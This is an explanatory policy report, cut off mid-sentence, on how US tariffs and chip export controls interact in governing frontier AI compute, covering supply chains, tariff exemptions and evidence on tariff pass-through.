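# Do broad trade tariffs help or hinder the governance of frontier AI compute?

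## What tariffs and chip controls each do

Frontier AI compute means the large clusters of advanced chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Advanced AI chips are processors, such as Nvidia's H200 and B300, that exceed the performance thresholds in US export rules. Governments that want some influence over AI have turned to these chips because officials can count them, find them and block their sale, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and move across borders undetected. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring or restricting access to the chips and the data centres that hold them. Its main tool is the export control, a rule that forbids sending an item to a particular destination, user or use without a government licence. The United States began using export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and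 has widened the rules several times since.

Tariffs are much older than chip controls and serve other purposes. A tariff is a tax on goods entering a country, usually a percentage of their declared value. The United States has raised tariffs on electronics since 2018, and on a larger scale since 2025, to respond to foreign trade practices, narrow trade deficits and bring factories back, and China has retaliated. Most of these are broad tariffs, which governments set by country or by wide product group without targeting a particular security risk. The same hardware now has to pass through both the tariff and chip control systems on its way to a data centre.

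### The route of one chip

The B300, an AI chip, crosses several borders before it is used. Nvidia, the largest American AI chip designer, designs it and outsources the manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Each chip has two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the dies with data quickly. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, or from Micron, an American firm that makes it in Taiwan and Japan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a packaging step called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that it takes roughly 16 weeks to get from logic die to shipment.

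TSMC's plant near Phoenix has not changed this route much yet. It now makes silicon for the same family of chips in volume, but every die still travels some 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*.

Next the chip goes into a server. The clearest public account of that step is a U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling for the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). It covers Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 trays with four AI chips in each, 72 in all. The trays reach Mexico from Taiwan already built. Workers there put them in the rack with a cooling manifold, fill the manifold with coolant, add the power module and network switch, connect the cables, test the rack and ship it to the United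 States. Mexico exported $46.9 billion of servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, just behind Taiwan, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026).

The rack ends up in a data centre, whose owner runs its own models on it or rents the capacity to customers over the internet. This kind of rental, called remote access, lets people use chips that have never been in their country.

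Very few firms operate along that route, which is much of the reason governments can hope to control the chip at all. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute governable. Big clusters need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so they are hard to hide. Sellers can withhold a physical chip from a buyer, but nobody can withhold a published algorithm. Inspectors can measure computing power and verify the figure. A handful of companies dominate design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

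That concentration is tightest in packaging and memory. According to Epoch AI, the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, since these also go into phones and PCs. By the end of 2025, however, they were taking roughly 80–85% of CoWoS packaging capacity and nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An inspector could therefore be almost certain that a large HBM order was for AI chips, but could infer little from a large order for logic wafers.

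The US has already used HBM as a control point. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before a new round of US export controls effectively closed the Chinese market. The US government had only three companies to monitor because no others produce HBM.

US officials also use the bottleneck in fabrication. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out extra checks for packaging companies and for foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. In effect, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data centre chip until evidence shows otherwise. This rule would be unworkable if hundreds of foundries could make such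 chips.

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan hold key chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Controls that the U.S. imposes alone therefore have limited effect.

### A tax at the border and a rule that follows the chip

A tariff lets goods into a country once the importer files an entry with customs and pays a duty. The importer can then use or sell the goods as other laws allow. Two US statutes matter most for electronics. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president charge duties once the Commerce Department has investigated whether the imports threaten national security, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* explains. The January 2026 chip tariff, which is based on Section 232, is a 25% duty on a narrow band of advanced chips, with exemptions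 for most uses inside the United States. Section 301 allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices, and the US has used it against China since 2018.

Export controls apply to goods leaving a country, and exporters cannot avoid them by paying. According to an explainer from PolicyRisk, a policy reference site, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its user and its intended use. BIS can approve a licence application, refuse it or attach conditions. It also keeps the Entity List of more than 600 foreign organisations, whose suppliers should expect a refusal. Exporters who ship without a required licence risk civil and criminal penalties.

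In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China, including the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. Under the terms in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The company receiving the chips must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter must show that the sale will not take foundry capacity away from American buyers.

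Tariffs and export controls also differ in how long they apply. Customs collects a tariff once, at entry. An export control stays with the chip through resale, re-export and changes of use. Since the November 2026 chip rule, it can apply when a foreign data centre starts renting large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Export controls can also reach chips that have never been in the United States, because the foreign direct product rule covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Washington can therefore regulate a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia, though it cannot tax one.

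Both the tariff and the licence apply to H200 chips made in Taiwan and sold to China. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the new case-by-case licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, so these chips have to enter the country before they can go to China under licence. The January 2026 tariff covers the H200. It exempts particular uses inside the United States but allows no drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. The 25% tariff therefore applies to each H200 licensed for China, raising revenue at the expense of either Nvidia or the Chinese buyer. The licence still determines who receives the chip and what they may do with it.

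### Classification, origin and value

Every importer must give each product a code from the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, the official list of goods and duty rates. Customs placed the GB300 rack, which holds 72 of the most powerful chips on sale, in subheading 8471.50. That code covers data-processing units in general, including much less powerful machines, and carries a basic duty of zero. Extra tariffs attach to codes, so the choice of code can greatly affect the duty owed. The annex to the January 2026 chip tariff (White House, 2026) covers goods under 8471.50 and two neighbouring codes, but only if they are, or contain, a chip within set performance limits. The Section 301 duties on Chinese semiconductors apply to other chapters of the schedule and do not overlap with the chip tariff, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.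 Export officials use a separate set of codes based on performance, with one for advanced chips and another for computers that contain them.

A server's country of origin determines which country-specific duties apply, but it is seldom obvious. The test is substantial transformation, meaning whether manufacturing in the last country gave the goods a new name, character or use. Customs held that the trays give the GB300 rack its essential character and that assembly in Mexico does not transform them, so the rack is Taiwanese for Section 301 and other additional duties. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, the same rack counts as North American because the agreement deems "digital processing units" under 8471.50 to originate there. KPMG (2023) describes a US trade court that acknowledged the difficulty of applying the substantial transformation test to assembled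 goods but still rejected a component-by-component approach. None of these origin rules depends on the source of the rack's memory, which is Korean, or on who will use the machine.

Most tariffs are a percentage of a good's declared value, which is normally based on the price the buyer paid and so covers much more than parts. In another ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered a large unit with a transaction value of $1.99 million, whose roughly 91,500 components were worth $1.13 million. A 25% duty would come to about $497,500 on the full price, but about $130,000 on only the $522,000 of parts from outside North America. Current American tariffs use both methods. The Council on Foreign Relations lists steel goods taxed on their whole value and some industrial machinery taxed only on its non-US content. The January 2026 chip tariff applies to the whole article, so a server that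 contains a covered chip and has no exemption is taxed on its rack and cooling system too. Export controls depend little on price. Their thresholds measure processing performance, and the H200 licence terms limit the number of units.

### What would count as helping

Saying that a tariff helps or hinders compute governance requires some idea of what compute governance is for. Four questions cover most of it:

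1. Do the authorities know where the chips are?
2. Do the controls keep barred users away from them, in person and over the internet?
3. Does frontier AI compute sit where a regulator can reach it?
4. Do the controls last, and do partner countries cooperate?

The first three draw on Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute can help governments see how AI is being developed, influence who builds what, and enforce rules. Cooperation is listed separately because so much of the supply chain lies outside the United States. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for several layers of control, including compute thresholds and checks on cloud customers, and warns that if each country acts alone, evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes.

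These aims can conflict. Shutting out Chinese buyers keeps advanced chips from them now, but it also gives Chinese firms a reason to build chips that no American agency will count or license. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, argues that this is already happening and that the controls are hastening China's progress. Gathering frontier AI compute inside the United States puts it within reach of American regulators, but other governments may see this as a loss, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. Close monitoring of chips can also expose private and commercial data. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of its November rule, commits the government both to spreading American technology around the world and to preventing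 its misuse.

People who favour compute governance disagree about which of these questions matter most. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (Sastry et al.) has 19 co-authors, who differ widely on which of its example measures, if any, would be desirable. Someone who cares mainly about denying China advanced chips will judge a tariff by the second question, while someone who wants international rules on dangerous AI training will give more weight to the fourth. They can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same tariff.

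### Three views of the tariffs

The US administration treats tariffs as leverage and as industrial policy. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026), the proclamation behind the chip tariff, cites a finding that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. It describes a plan to negotiate with other countries alongside a narrow tariff, then impose a broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has described the broad tariff in the same terms, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Compute governance is not the stated aim, but the tariffs could arguably help it. American officials can more easily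 track chips made and packaged in American factories, and a trading partner that wants a lower tariff might agree to stricter chip controls in return.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued before the chip tariff took effect that tariffs on all semiconductor imports would raise hardware costs for American AI firms, and that taxing essential components from friendly countries could weaken the US position the tariffs were meant to strengthen. CCIA, a technology trade association and so an interested party, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that extending chip and server tariffs to data centres would cost about $180 billion a year. The worry for compute governance is that more expensive hardware pushes data centres abroad, and that tariffs annoy the governments whose cooperation export controls depend on. Park (2026), in *Washington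 needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that export controls already put uneven costs on allied economies, which Washington must offset if it wants their cooperation to last. A tariff on the same countries' goods adds to those costs.

Alternatively, tariffs may hardly matter here. The American Action Forum, another Washington think tank, does not include them in its list of what undermines chip controls, which covers smuggling, inconsistent enforcement among allies, rivals' ability to find other paths, and costs to American firms. Tariffs have also mostly not applied to the hardware in question. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 without any significant chip tariff, because the tariff exempts data centres. At 25%, the duty on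 those imports would have been about $36 billion, or $72 billion over a full year. CCIA's figure is much larger, so it must assume wider coverage, higher rates or fast growth in imports.

This last view holds only if the exemption stays in place. The Commerce Department was due to update the president on data centre chips by 1 July 2026 so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found that the department had still not published the update by late August.

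## Which US tariffs reach AI chips and servers

The data centre exemption is one of several reasons AI hardware enters the United States almost untaxed. Since 2018, three administrations have added tariffs on electronics under several laws, and the exemptions vary by tariff. Whether a tariff applies to a chip or server depends on where it was made, its customs code and, for one tariff, how the buyer plans to use it.

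### Duties on Chinese chips

The oldest of these tariffs applies only to goods made in China. In August 2017 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which runs Section 301 cases, began investigating Chinese practices that forced foreign companies to hand over technology. Duties followed in two rounds, on 6 July and 23 August 2018, according to the USTR notice *Initiation of Second Four-Year Review China 301 Tariffs* (2026), and USTR later added more. Chips came in with the August round, at 25%. The Biden administration reviewed the duties and doubled the rate on chips to 50% from 1 January 2025, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin explains in *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*

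The 50% rate covers 18 subheadings of the tariff schedule, including raw silicon, wafers, transistors, processors and memory. It applies to Chinese chips imported on their own, but not to those inside other products, such as washing machines. It barely affects frontier AI compute, because China makes neither the logic dies nor the memory in the chips that American data centres buy.

USTR has prepared a second duty on the same 18 subheadings. It opened another investigation in December 2024, into China's efforts to dominate chipmaking, and a year later announced a tariff with a starting rate of 0%. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027 to a figure USTR has promised to announce by 24 May. In Sheppard Mullin's reading, the zero rate avoids disturbing the trade truce and lets the president set the later rate according to how talks with China go.

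Section 301 tariffs lapse after four years unless an American industry that benefits from them asks to keep them, and USTR opened its second four-year review of the 2018 duties in May 2026.

### Country tariffs and their exemptions

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world's goods, with a rate for each country. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign commerce in an emergency. The rate on Chinese goods reached 125% within about a week. Days later the administration exempted smartphones, computers and other electronics, a relief for importers such as Apple and Dell (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump spares smartphones, computers, electronics from 125% China tariffs*). The exempt goods accounted for $390 billion of imports, including $101 billion from China (TweakTown, *President Trump removes tariffs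 off semiconductors, PC chips headed to the US*). The administration said the exemption would give companies time to move production to the United States.

The exemption did not cover a separate 20% tariff on all Chinese goods, which also rested on IEEPA. That tariff was added to the Section 301 duty, so in the spring of 2025 the total tariff on a Chinese chip was generally 70%, while the tariff on a Taiwanese chip was zero.

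The emergency tariffs lasted less than a year. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Forced Labor, Meet Section 301*, 2026). Four days later the administration put a 10% tariff on nearly all imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge for up to 150 days unless Congress extends it. *US implements global 10% import tariff under Section 122* (2026), by the accounting firm EY, lists "specified electronics" among the exceptions.

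On 24 July 2026, as the surcharge expired, USTR replaced it with Section 301 tariffs on 60 economies, officially because they fail to ban imports made with forced labour or fail to enforce the ban. The White House's *Actions by the United States in the Investigations under Section 301* (2026) sets the rate at 10% for some countries, including Mexico, Malaysia and India, and at 12.5% for most others, including China, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Taiwan's 10% and the 12.5% for Japan and South Korea are totals that include the normal duty. This makes little difference for computer hardware, because the normal duty on servers is zero. Taiwanese hardware with a zero duty and no exemption owes the full 10%.

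The administration has described these tariffs as covering 99.4% of American imports. That figure is the share of imports that comes from the 60 economies, and much of that share is exempt, as the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce points out in *US June durable goods orders edge up*. The exemptions cover semiconductors, certain raw materials and all goods already under Section 232 tariffs. The law firm Steptoe, in *From IEEPA to Section 301* (2026), found that USTR largely carried over the exemptions from the two earlier tariffs and added 471 products, including chipmaking equipment. Computers had been exempt since April 2025, so servers very probably still are.

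These tariffs look harder to overturn than the ones they replaced. Steptoe notes that Section 301, unlike IEEPA, explicitly authorises tariffs, and that USTR held the required investigations and hearings. It adds that a federal appeals court has already upheld USTR's power to widen the duties on China. Trump's memorandum also treats the tariff on each economy as a separate action, so a court that struck one down would leave the other 59 in place. The exemptions are less secure because USTR can change or end them without Congress's approval, subject to the president's direction.

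### The January 2026 chip tariff

One tariff now in force targets AI chips directly. The Commerce Secretary sent President Trump the results of a Section 232 investigation into semiconductors on 22 December 2025. Trump signed the resulting proclamation on 14 January 2026, and the 25% duty took effect the next day. Whether the duty applies to an import depends on its customs code, the performance of the chip inside and its intended use.

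The January tariff applies under three subheadings: 8471.50 for processing units such as servers, 8471.80 for other computer units, and 8473.30 for computer parts and accessories, such as circuit boards. Bare integrated circuits fall under a different heading, 8542, where the duties on Chinese chips apply. In practice, the January tariff is a duty on AI chips already mounted on a board or built into a machine.

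The performance test is unusually precise. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. The test also uses memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory. A product meets the test if its chip falls inside one of two bands:

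| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, which puts it in the first band. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, falls in the second band. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names these two chips as examples of what the tariff covers, and the bands are so narrow that few other products could fit.

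The bands have upper limits as well as lower ones, so the tariff doesn't cover faster chips. The B300 has a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, well above both bands, so no chip tariff applies to a GB300 rack, whoever buys it and however they use it. Nvidia's older H100 has about the same processing performance as the H200, but its slower memory puts it below the first band. Taxing the H200 but not its predecessor or successors makes little sense as a way to reduce reliance on foreign AI chips in general, but more sense as a way to collect money on particular chips as they pass through the country. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, describes the covered goods as ones "not intended for use in the United States", which in practice mainly means chips on their way to China.

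Products inside the bands are still exempt if they are for one of seven uses in the United States:

- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer electronics outside data centres, such as gaming, personal computers and cars
- civil industrial equipment, such as factory robots
- the public sector

The Commerce Secretary can also exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain.

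Some of these terms have surprising definitions. A "startup" is any company that qualifies as an "emerging growth company" in securities law, which can have annual revenue of up to roughly $1.2 billion. A "U.S. data center" must need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load dedicated to AI. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run roughly 70,000 chips after allowing for cooling. The data center exemption therefore suits companies that build frontier AI compute. A cloud provider that adds 20 megawatts of H200s to an existing site does not meet the definition and would seem to owe the 25% tariff unless it qualifies for another exemption. It might qualify under research and development, which is defined broadly and includes improving prototypes and new processes.

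Besides ruling out refunds on re-export, the proclamation restricts the use of foreign trade zones, which are sites inside the United States that customs law treats as foreign territory. Companies often bring parts into a zone, assemble them and pay duty at the rate for the finished product, which may be lower. Covered goods must enter a zone under a status that fixes their classification on entry, so assembly there cannot change the duty. To limit stacking, goods subject to the chip tariff were exempt from the IEEPA country tariffs and remain exempt from other Section 232 tariffs.

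Because of the bands, the data centre exemption explains only part of the best-known figure about this tariff, the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered in the first half of 2026 with almost no chip tariff. Hsiao credits the exemption for that figure, and it clearly matters for servers with H200s. But machines with newer Nvidia chips would have owed no chip tariff even without it, and the same is true of ordinary servers with no AI chip, which come in under the same subheading. If the president cancelled only the exemption, most of the hardware now going into frontier data centres would still enter free of the chip tariff.

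### Phase 2

The proclamation set out a wider tariff as a second step, and several of its deadlines have passed. Officials were to report on trade negotiations within 90 days, by mid-April 2026, and the data centre update was due on 1 July. The president also reserved the power to take other measures if negotiations produced no agreement within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 July.

In August, the Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reported that the administration was preparing tariffs on imported semiconductors that could extend to data centre servers, laptops and games consoles, with exemptions that depend on a company's investment in American chipmaking. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* added that the administration might also end the data centre exemption.

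Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on 2 September that the administration was working on a "targeted" policy, which he compared to its treatment of pharmaceuticals. Companies producing in the United States would pay nothing, he said, while companies that do not build there should expect tariffs, as The Korea Times reported in *Lutnick* (2026). Law360, covering his remarks that day, described a broad tariff. Both descriptions could be accurate if the tariff covers many kinds of chip but falls only on companies without American factories. Phase 2 has no published rate, product list or start date.

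Stan notes that the proclamation contemplates tariffs on semiconductors and "their derivative products", and reads that phrase as covering assembled servers. Servers containing an H200 or MI325X are already covered, so Phase 2 would add servers with other chips. Its effect on AI hardware would depend on whether the administration widened the performance bands, dropped the data centre exemption, or did both. If it only widened the bands, large American data centres would still pay nothing, and smaller buyers would bear the cost. If it only dropped the exemption, the tariff would reach just two ageing chips. The duty would apply in full to frontier AI compute only if the administration did both, and Lutnick's remarks suggest that even then some suppliers would be exempt because of their American factories.

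### The November 2026 proposal

The chip tariff has not changed, but USTR has moved to raise the country tariffs again. In March 2026, USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026) opened a second set of Section 301 cases, on "structural excess capacity", meaning factories that produce far more than their home market needs. On 25 November, USTR (2026) ruled that 14 of the 16 economies under investigation had policies that were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It has not yet made a finding on Mexico or Norway, so the proposed increase leaves out Mexico, where much of the rack assembly for American AI servers takes place.

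Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists the proposed maximum rates:

| Economy | Proposed maximum |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35%, or 20% with a trade agreement |
| India | 25%, or 17% with a trade agreement |
| Singapore | 20%, or 10% with a trade agreement |
| China | 20%, with lower or zero rates for listed goods |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% |
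| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15%, including the normal duty |

Where both the new tariffs and the forced-labour tariffs apply, importers would pay only the higher rate, according to IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). An importer that now owes 10% on a Taiwanese connector would owe 15%, not the combined 25%. The 20% ceiling for China matches the rate in the trade truce, which suggests that USTR is using firmer legal authority to restore roughly the tariff levels that the Supreme Court removed.

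None of these tariffs is in force. The public can comment, or ask to speak at hearings, until 5 January 2027. IndustryWeek reports that the tariffs could start in January at the earliest, though USTR has given no date for its final decisions. Some trade specialists doubt that the tariffs would achieve their stated aim. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (CSIS), argues that they will set back American efforts to deal with global excess capacity.

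Chips and computers appear to be exempt again. An (2026) reports in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews that the USTR notice excludes goods covered by Section 232 tariffs, naming steel, aluminium, copper, cars, semiconductors and patented medicines. An annex also excludes IT equipment, whatever its use. Oddly, USTR had named semiconductors and cars as leading examples of South Korean overproduction, yet it left both out of the tariff. The annex exclusion is more useful for AI hardware because it would keep servers out of the tariff even if officials decided that chips on which no Section 232 duty is owed do not count as covered by Section 232.

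### What pays instead

The broad tariffs have mostly exempted AI chips and servers but applied to other goods that data centres need. Every country-wide tariff since April 2025 has exempted chips and, as far as the published accounts show, computers. The metals tariffs have no exemption for data centres. Steel and aluminium are taxed at 50%, and finished goods made largely of either metal are taxed at 25% of their full value, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Semi-finished copper products are also taxed at 50%. Power-grid components are taxed at 15% until 2028, and these should include the large transformers that lower grid electricity to a voltage data centres can use.

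Smaller electronic parts also fare worse than chips. After the forced-labour tariffs took effect, the Global Electronics Association (2026), an industry body, welcomed the exemptions but said its members' main concern was still access to basic components. It named printed circuits, connectors and power conversion parts, which American manufacturers import because domestic factories do not make enough of them. Servers contain these parts, so a company that imports a finished server may pay no duty, while one that assembles the same server in the United States pays duty on some of its parts. This works against the administration's aim of bringing production back to the United States.

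Two groups of chips are exceptions to the pattern. The tariff on chips made in China is 50%, but these chips are not used to train frontier models. The tariff on the H200 and MI325X is 25% and applies mostly when they are headed abroad. Steptoe notes that goods already under Section 232 tariffs are exempt from the forced-labour tariffs. Steel is one of these goods, so most cells in the last column below refer to the metals tariffs.

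| Tariff | AI chip | Server | Transformer | Steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 301 on China, since 2018 | 50% if made in China | Outside the chip list; other lists may apply if made in China | Other lists may apply if made in China | Other lists may apply if made in China |
| IEEPA country tariffs, April 2025 to February 2026 | Exempt after a few days, except for 20% on Chinese goods | Exempt after a few days, except for 20% on Chinese goods | Country rate, unless under the metals tariffs | Metals tariffs instead |
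| Section 122 surcharge, February to July 2026 | Exempt | Exempt | 10% on any part outside the metals tariffs | Metals tariffs instead |
| Section 301 on forced labour, since July 2026 | Exempt | Very probably exempt | 10% or 12.5%, unless under the metals tariffs | Metals tariffs instead |
| Section 232 on metals | None | Generally none | 15% until 2028, as a power-grid component | 50% |
| Section 232 on chips, since January 2026 | 25% on the H200 and MI325X, with seven exempt uses | 25% if it contains either chip, with the same exempt uses | None | None |
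| Section 301 on excess capacity, proposed | Exempt | Exempt as IT equipment | Up to the country maximum, unless under the metals tariffs | Metals tariffs instead |

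## Who pays the tariffs and what they add to the cost of AI computing

A 25% tariff may raise the price an American company pays for a product by less than 25%. The importer pays the duty, but the foreign seller may bear part of it by cutting its price to keep the sale. Pass-through is the share of a tariff that shows up in the buyer's price. If a seller charges $100 for a component both before and after a 25% tariff, the buyer pays $125 and pass-through is 100%. If the seller drops the price to $90, the duty is $22.50, the buyer pays $112.50 and pass-through is 50%.

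Most economists who have studied the large rounds of US tariffs in 2018–19 and 2025 find that American buyers paid nearly all of the tax, though one recent estimate puts their share at about half. This evidence applies better to steel and electrical parts than to AI chips, most of which have entered the country untaxed.

### Prices in 2018 and 2019

The first round of tariffs fell mainly on Chinese goods, so economists could compare them with similar goods from elsewhere. Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019) compared the twelve-month change in each product's pre-duty price with the change in its tariff. They controlled for price trends in each product and exporting country, so that a general fall in the price of drills, for example, would not look like a response to the tariff. Foreign exporters did not lower their prices at all, so pass-through was 100%, as Amiti and colleagues at the Federal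 Reserve Bank of New York recall in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* (2026).

Fajgelbaum, Goldberg, Kennedy and Khandelwal (2020) also found complete pass-through. They estimated that American buyers of imports lost $51 billion but that the economy's net loss was only $7.2 billion, because the government collected revenue and domestic producers earned more.

Shoppers bore much less of the tariffs' cost than importers did. Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) found in *Tariff Passthrough at the Border and at the Store* that prices at the border rose almost in line with the tariffs, but shop prices of affected goods mostly rose only a little more than those of other goods. This suggests that retailers accepted lower margins. They had also stocked up before the tariffs took full effect, so the lower margins may not have lasted. Foreign exporters barely cut their prices, but American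 exporters did cut theirs on goods that faced foreign retaliation.

The border price matters more than the retail price for data centres, because cloud companies buy servers by the thousand directly from manufacturers, with no retailer to absorb part of the tariff.

### Why the 2025 estimates disagree

The second round was much larger. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, calculate that average US duties rose from 2.4% to 9.6%, and that American importers bore 90% of the increase. Several other teams came out close to that:

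- Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, estimated 94%, which Gopinath and Neiman revised to 92% in the published article.
- Amiti and colleagues repeated their earlier method and found 94% for the first eight months of 2025 and 86% by November, according to ITIF (2026).
- Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *America's own goal*, a study of 25 million shipments from Germany's Kiel Institute, estimated 96%. When US tariffs on Brazil and India jumped, exporters there held their prices and shipped less.
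- Azzimonti and Titcomb (2026), in *U.S. Import Tariffs in 2025*, found close to 100%.

The trade economist Caroline Freund is the outlier. In *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, she used monthly data on detailed product categories from 50 countries and found that foreign exporters absorbed 40–50% of the tariff increases. Her main estimate is that American importers paid 53%, according to Durante and York in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*.

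Much of the gap comes from weighting. Most studies count every pairing of a product and a country equally, so a trade worth $100 influences the result as much as one worth $100 billion. Freund weights each pairing by its value before the tariffs. Big exporters with market power absorbed 50–65% of the tariff and small ones passed on most or all of it, so her average is lower. Weighting had less effect in Gopinath and Neiman's data, lowering their 2025 estimate from 94% to 88%. It lowered their 2018–19 estimate from 80% to 64%. The weighted figures are more relevant for data centres because a few very large suppliers dominate the trade.

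Estimates of who pays also depend on how economists measure prices, as toys show. UC San Diego Today's *Are Tariffs Making Prices Go Up* reports Freund's finding that the tariff on Chinese toys and dolls rose by 28 percentage points and Chinese exporters cut their prices by 22%, absorbing roughly 80% of the increase. Gopinath and Neiman put pass-through for dolls, toys and games at 105%, although nearly 80% of those imports came from China. Freund divides the value of imports by their quantity, while Gopinath and Neiman's toy figure uses an official index that follows goods of fixed quality. If importers switch from a $30 doll to a $20 doll, Freund's measure falls and the index does not. Ahn and colleagues, whose work Durante and York summarise, found that this kind of switching explains the fall in pre-tariff prices in 2025. Freund's method removes some of this effect but probably not all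 of it, so her 47% is best read as an upper estimate of what exporters absorbed on average.

Estimates of who pays also depend on which tariff rate researchers use. In September 2025 the average announced rate was 27.4%, but importers paid only 14.1% because of exemptions, shipping delays and uneven enforcement. For goods from Taiwan, the announced rate was 28% but importers paid 8%, mainly because chips were exempt. A study that compared prices with the announced rates would find low pass-through simply because many importers never paid the tariff. Azzimonti and Titcomb, like Gopinath and Neiman, use the duties that importers paid.

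Prices of non-fuel imports stayed largely flat through September 2025, as full pass-through of the tariffs predicts. These prices exclude the duty, so if they stay flat while the tariff goes up, the American buyer is paying the tariff. Supporters of tariffs have objected that prices did not rise much, and Coalition for Prosperous America's *What the data say about prices, exporters, and who bears the cost*, a reply to the Kiel study, cites these flat prices.

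The low figures for retail prices are also consistent with high pass-through at the border, because the import cost is only part of the retail price and shops can cut their margins. *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez, 2025) used daily prices from major American retailers and found a retail pass-through of 20%, meaning that a 10% tariff raises the shelf price by about 2%. Prices of domestic goods also rose, about half as fast as those of imports. Tariffs on steel or transformers may likewise let American producers charge more, which would raise a data centre's costs even when it buys domestic goods.

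### Would chip sellers absorb part of a tariff?

None of these studies isolates AI chips, but Gopinath and Neiman report results by industry. Pass-through was 114% for electrical equipment, 95% for primary metals and 90% for fabricated metals, so data centre builders have probably borne nearly all of the tariffs on those goods. It was only 44% for communications equipment. For semiconductors and other electronic components it was 134%, meaning that pre-duty prices rose along with tariffs. That rise was probably due more to strong demand for chips that year than to the tariffs.

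Theory gives some reason to expect lower pass-through on AI chips. In Gopinath and Neiman's model,

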